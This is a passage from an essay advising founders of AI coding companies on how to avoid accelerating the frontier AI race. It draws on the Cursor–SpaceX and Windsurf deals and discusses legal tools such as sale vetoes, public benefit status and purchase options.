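The history of these laboratories supports precise rules more than it supports avoiding business altogether.Vague terms such as "almost no chance" and "probably good" leave a founder plenty of room to reach the profitable answer, while a ban on sales to a dozen named companies leaves very little. Christiano's second condition also helps, because it makes other people's judgement matter. HoloAI's founder judged their own product harshly, but the company was making little money, which made the decision easier than it would be for the owner of a fast-growing coding tool.

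Some rules also have different effects when many companies follow them. The use-only rule looks harmless when one company follows it, but if 1,000 companies each paid the same supplier $2 million a year, their $2 billion would bring its revenue forward by about three days. All of them would still be following the rule, because they would only be using existing models.

If independent companies followed the narrow-services rule and the laboratories didn't, customers who wanted a general coding agent would have to buy one from a laboratory, which would keep the whole subscription instead of the 40% that the example product passes on. Independent companies would lose business and the race might go slightly faster, although the laboratories could no longer copy those companies' ideas. Habryka's rule would work much better if everyone, including the laboratories, followed it, because nobody would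 be betting on very powerful AI.

If every company followed a rule that requires a safety benefit, most of the software industry would have to shut down. But the rule would work well for safety organisations. If they all measured how much their work adds to general capabilities, funders could compare them and stop paying for capabilities research labelled as safety.

### The lack of formal guidance

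Companies that build on other companies' models have very little formal guidance. General codes of professional ethics include a duty for engineers to avoid harm, and laboratories have policies for their own models. But no investor, accelerator or professional body appears to have published a standard for judging how much such a company speeds up the frontier race. A founder has to rely on a checklist for researchers, a philosopher's general principle and opinions from internet forums.

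The closest thing from the start-up world is a piece by Andon Labs on running an AI safety company as a Y Combinator start-up. It offers founders a formula for doing good:

**impact = magnitude × direction**

A founder should therefore choose something that does more good than harm and then make it influential. The piece also repeats Y Combinator's advice to charge more. According to the piece, this suits safety companies especially well because customers have few alternatives. This is one company's advice, not Y Combinator policy.

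The formula is a useful warning, because a harmful company does more harm as it grows. It is less helpful to people who don't know whether their company would do good or harm, and most people who consider building a general coding agent don't know. Investors and accelerators mainly help companies grow, and in most industries they have little reason to ask whether a successful product will harm outsiders.

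Investors could easily ask on their application forms whether a company trains general models or sells to laboratories that do, and what it would do if a laboratory wanted to buy its methods. The answers wouldn't settle whether the product is good for the world, but they would quickly distinguish the accounting tool from the environment supplier and give investors a written commitment to compare with what the company does later.

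## Keeping the limits: investors, suppliers and buyers

A founder can start with a harmless product and still end up helping a lab build frontier models. Investors eventually want to sell their shares, suppliers can change whom they serve, and the highest bidder may be a company in the AI race. Cursor went from an editor built on other companies' models to part of a frontier lab in about four years.

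### How Cursor joined the race

Four MIT graduates started Cursor in 2022. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), developers liked being able to choose among several suppliers' models and to arrange for nobody to keep their data. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) estimates Cursor's annualised revenue at $65 million in November 2024 and $200 million in April 2025. A year later the investor Tomasz Tunguz put it at $2 billion.

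By then Cursor had its own agent model, Composer, and was training it on customers' reactions. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI two months earlier. Tunguz describes a $10 billion collaboration that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. SpaceX had huge data centres, but the popularity of its Grok models had collapsed, while Cursor had a product that programmers used.

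Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in June to pay the $60 billion in its own shares. It completed the purchase on August 14. SpaceX said in June that the two companies had been training a model together for months, and that it looked forward to working with Cursor's team "to advance our frontier AI capabilities" (Fortune, 2026). Cursor was therefore helping a frontier laboratory before the laboratory owned it, so a founder who waited for a takeover offer before reviewing the company's limits would have been months too late.

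### OpenAI's cutoff and its reversal

On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Musk's companies as the reason. It says Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control.

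Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Anthropic offered to add computing capacity so that Cursor could keep using Claude. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), users could keep using OpenAI's models after the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent work, though not for autocomplete or background agents, or by installing OpenAI's coding extension in the editor.

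In the end OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On November 12 it extended access without setting a new deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

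OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams, so the new protections may be substantial, but outsiders can't check them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses about other motives. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before listing on the stock market, and SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nothing confirms these guesses, but a founder still shouldn't count on a supplier to withhold a product from a rival laboratory when the supplier could make money by serving that rival.

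### What SpaceX's laboratory gained

ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that SpaceX merged Cursor's product and machine-learning teams with its own AI unit and made Truell a senior vice president there. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on November 30. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX's own command-line coding tool looks the same but now runs Cursor's software for coordinating agents. ITmedia also describes a new window for managing tens to hundreds of agents at once. A small team reportedly built it in weeks with the help of agents, though they had expected it to take months.

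That software may be worth more to a laboratory than an ordinary scaffold, since any remaining overhang seems most likely to be in coordinating many agents. The staff also have experience training agent models. SpaceX was still behind the leading laboratories, so these gains help it catch up before they speed up progress at the frontier.

How SpaceX uses Cursor's data is less clear. SpaceX trains frontier models, and it now controls the record of which edits customers kept or rejected if they haven't turned on privacy mode. Users can still choose Claude or Google's models in Grok Build, but their subscription fees now go to SpaceX.

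### Windsurf loses its supplier, its buyer and its leaders

Windsurf, another editor built on rented models, had a similar experience in 2025, though the company never became part of a laboratory. That spring, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. In June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct Claude capacity with less than a week's notice. International Business Times says Anthropic blocked access because of the reports, but users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, although OpenAI didn't own Windsurf at the time and never acquired it.

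OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July without a sale. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. The $2.4 billion deal also gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Within days Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and the contracts of most employees. Anthropic then made its models available to Windsurf again.

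Google didn't buy Windsurf, so a promise that applied only to a sale of the company wouldn't have covered the deal. Google's later arrangement with Mechanize also left Mechanize under its existing owners. A founder's limits therefore need to cover licences and group hiring as well as sales. A company can't stop its engineers from resigning, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. But the company can refuse to license its technology, and its founders can promise not to take their team to an AI lab.

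### What suppliers' competition clauses limit

Anthropic and OpenAI ban using their models' output to build rivals, mainly to prevent distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. A coding company may not, for example, collect Claude's solutions to 100,000 programming tasks and train its own agent on them. As of 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms also banned using its service to build a competing product. Read literally, that could cover any coding agent that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic sells to many such companies anyway, so they depend on its tolerance as well as the wording of its terms.

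A company can still enter the race without breaking these clauses. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on an open-weight model from a different laboratory. A coding company can also sell training environments, license its scaffold or accept a laboratory's takeover offer. The clauses also don't stop the supplier from copying the company's popular features into its own coding tool.

Only the supplier can enforce its clause, by closing the account or going to court, and it first has to notice the violation. Requests made for distillation can look like ordinary programming work. OpenAI could cite Musk's own testimony against xAI, but few suppliers will have evidence like that.

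These clauses protect the supplier's business, and the supplier can waive them whenever doing so is profitable. They may ease some of the competitive pressure on the leading laboratories by making it harder for weaker ones to copy them. But they don't limit how fast the leaders can advance, so a founder who doesn't want to train a competing agent has to make a separate promise not to.

### The cost of refusing a laboratory's offer

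Selling the company to a laboratory could undo years of restraint. On the earlier assumptions, one extra person at a laboratory advances frontier research by about 105 minutes over two years. A sale that moves 20 engineers into a laboratory for two years would therefore advance it by about 35 hours, compared with 1.5 minutes from the example product's payments to its supplier.

Take the founder who has a 5% chance of selling the company for $200 million and would donate half of their own $40 million. Suppose half of the likely buyers are frontier laboratories or own one. If the founder will sell to anyone, the 20 engineers have a 2.5% chance of ending up at a laboratory, which adds 52.5 minutes to the expected speed-up. If the founder refuses those buyers and finds no others, the chance of a sale falls to 2.5%.

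| Policy | Expected donations | Expected speed-up | Going ahead pays if a day's delay is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to anyone | $1 million | 54 minutes | $27 million |
| Refuse laboratories | $500,000 | 1.5 minutes | $480 million |

A founder who values a day's delay at $110 million, as in the earlier health-charity example, should build the company only if they can commit to not selling it to a laboratory. This assumes that none of the 20 engineers would otherwise have joined a laboratory. If 70% of them would have, the threshold for selling to anyone rises to about $83 million, still below $110 million. Refusing laboratories may also cost less than the figure in the table, since another buyer might pay nearly as much.

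Investors would also lose half of their expected return from a sale, and most wouldn't regard a slower race as compensation. Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years, so they need their companies to be sold or listed on a stock market. A founder should tell them about the limit and write it into the company's charter before taking their money. Some will then offer less or decline to invest, but those who invest will have agreed to the limit. A founder who waits until after the investment will probably need the investors' consent.

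### Legal and practical tools

Founders often try to protect their plans by keeping control of the votes. If their shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, founders with 20% of the shares have about 71% of the votes, and they keep a majority until their stake falls to about 9%. Investors may still have separate rights to block a sale or to force other shareholders to join one. The founders can enforce their voting rights in court, but nobody can force them to use their votes to keep the limits. If the company received a $60 billion offer, founders with a 20% stake would be deciding whether to accept $12 billion for themselves.

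A company can also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, the directors of such a company have to balance that purpose against shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them some legal protection if they turn down the highest bid. But only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status, as xAI did in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and both are still in the AI race.

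A veto on sale is stronger because it can bind founders who change their minds. The company issues a special share to an independent foundation, which gets no profits and no say in daily business but can block certain decisions. The German search engine Ecosia gave the Purpose Foundation a similar veto over its sale in 2018. At a coding company, the veto should cover a sale to any listed laboratory or its owner, a licence of the company's agent software, the sale of user data, and any change to the veto itself. The foundation can enforce the veto in court if it has money for lawyers and doesn't depend on the founders for income.

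The company can promise in its customer contracts to delete users' sessions and feedback before a new owner takes control. The promise should also name the models trained on this material, because deleting the records doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. Customers can sue for breach of contract if they find out in time, and an outside auditor could confirm the deletion before the sale closes. Regulators can sometimes act too, as in 2000, when the US Federal Trade Commission sued Toysmart, a failing online toy shop, for trying to sell customer records it had promised never to share.

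A company that uses more than one supplier can more easily refuse a supplier's demands. OpenAI's threat to Cursor mattered much less when OpenAI handled 5% of Cursor's traffic than it would have at 90%. No outsider can enforce this independence, but the board can test it by having engineers switch off one supplier for a day and count how many tasks fail. Some companies, like Cursor, reduce their dependence by training their own agent, but doing so can bring them into the AI race. Renting an open-weight model as a backup gives much of the same protection without that risk.

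The company can also write down exactly when it will stop doing something. For example, the conditions might require it to close a laboratory's accounts within 30 days of discovering them, or to stop training its agent if the agent beats its supplier's best model on a named test. The board can enforce these conditions, and so can the foundation if its veto covers changes to them. If the company publishes them, employees and customers can see when it breaks one and leave.

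A young company can't spend much on lawyers, so the veto and the deletion promise should come first. Voting control alone protects the founders better than it protects the public. The veto and the promise are also much easier to agree on when the company has few shareholders and no takeover offer.

### Selling the chance of an enormous fortune

Another way to keep a promise is to reduce the reward for breaking it. A proposal on LessWrong would have the founder sell an option to buy the company for $1 billion. If the company became worth more, the option's holder would collect the excess. A founder who owned a fifth would receive $200 million whether the company was worth $1 billion or $60 billion, and so would gain nothing financially by betting on very powerful AI to reach the higher figure. Selling the option would also raise some money immediately for donations that might otherwise come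 too late.

Who holds the option matters a great deal. Cursor gave the owner of a frontier laboratory an option to buy the company for $60 billion, and lost its independence within months. In a safer version, the holder would receive the excess in cash or non-voting shares, but not control. A charity could hold the option, though even a charity would profit from the company becoming enormous. Investors may refuse any version that covers their shares, because venture funds rely on a few huge successes to pay for their failures. The founder could still sell an option on their own shares.

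The main objection is that OpenAI did not keep its profit cap. In 2019 it limited its first outside investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In 2025 it reorganised and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. By then it needed enormous sums from investors, who preferred no limit. A coding company that did well enough for a billion-dollar option to matter might face the same pressure to buy the option back.

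An option is somewhat harder to remove than OpenAI's cap, because an independent holder would have a valuable contract and a strong reason to defend it in court. OpenAI's cap benefited its own non-profit, whose directors helped negotiate the change. But an option holder who cares only about money would sell it back for a high enough price. The proposal therefore works best alongside a veto whose holder can't profit from giving it up.

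### Signs of drift

Cursor's own agent model, its joint training with SpaceX and the purchase option could each have looked like an ordinary business decision at the time. A founder can list such decisions in advance and have someone who owns no shares in the company review each one before it goes ahead.

| Sign of drift | Review before going ahead |
|---|---|
| First customer that trains frontier models | Check the list of refused customers, and estimate how much the product would speed up that customer's research |
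| First in-house model | Decide whether it does one small job or finishes long tasks by itself, and set a limit on training |
| Relaxed data terms | Find out who could train on the data, including a future owner, and ask customers again |
| One supplier handles more than half of the traffic | Test a backup, and list the demands the company couldn't refuse |
| A laboratory offers to buy training tasks or license the scaffold | Estimate the speed-up, and ask the veto holder for a decision |
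| A partner asks for joint training or an option to buy | Find out who owns the partner, and treat the request as a takeover offer |
| New investment would leave the founders with less than half the votes | Move any promise that depends on their votes into the charter before signing |
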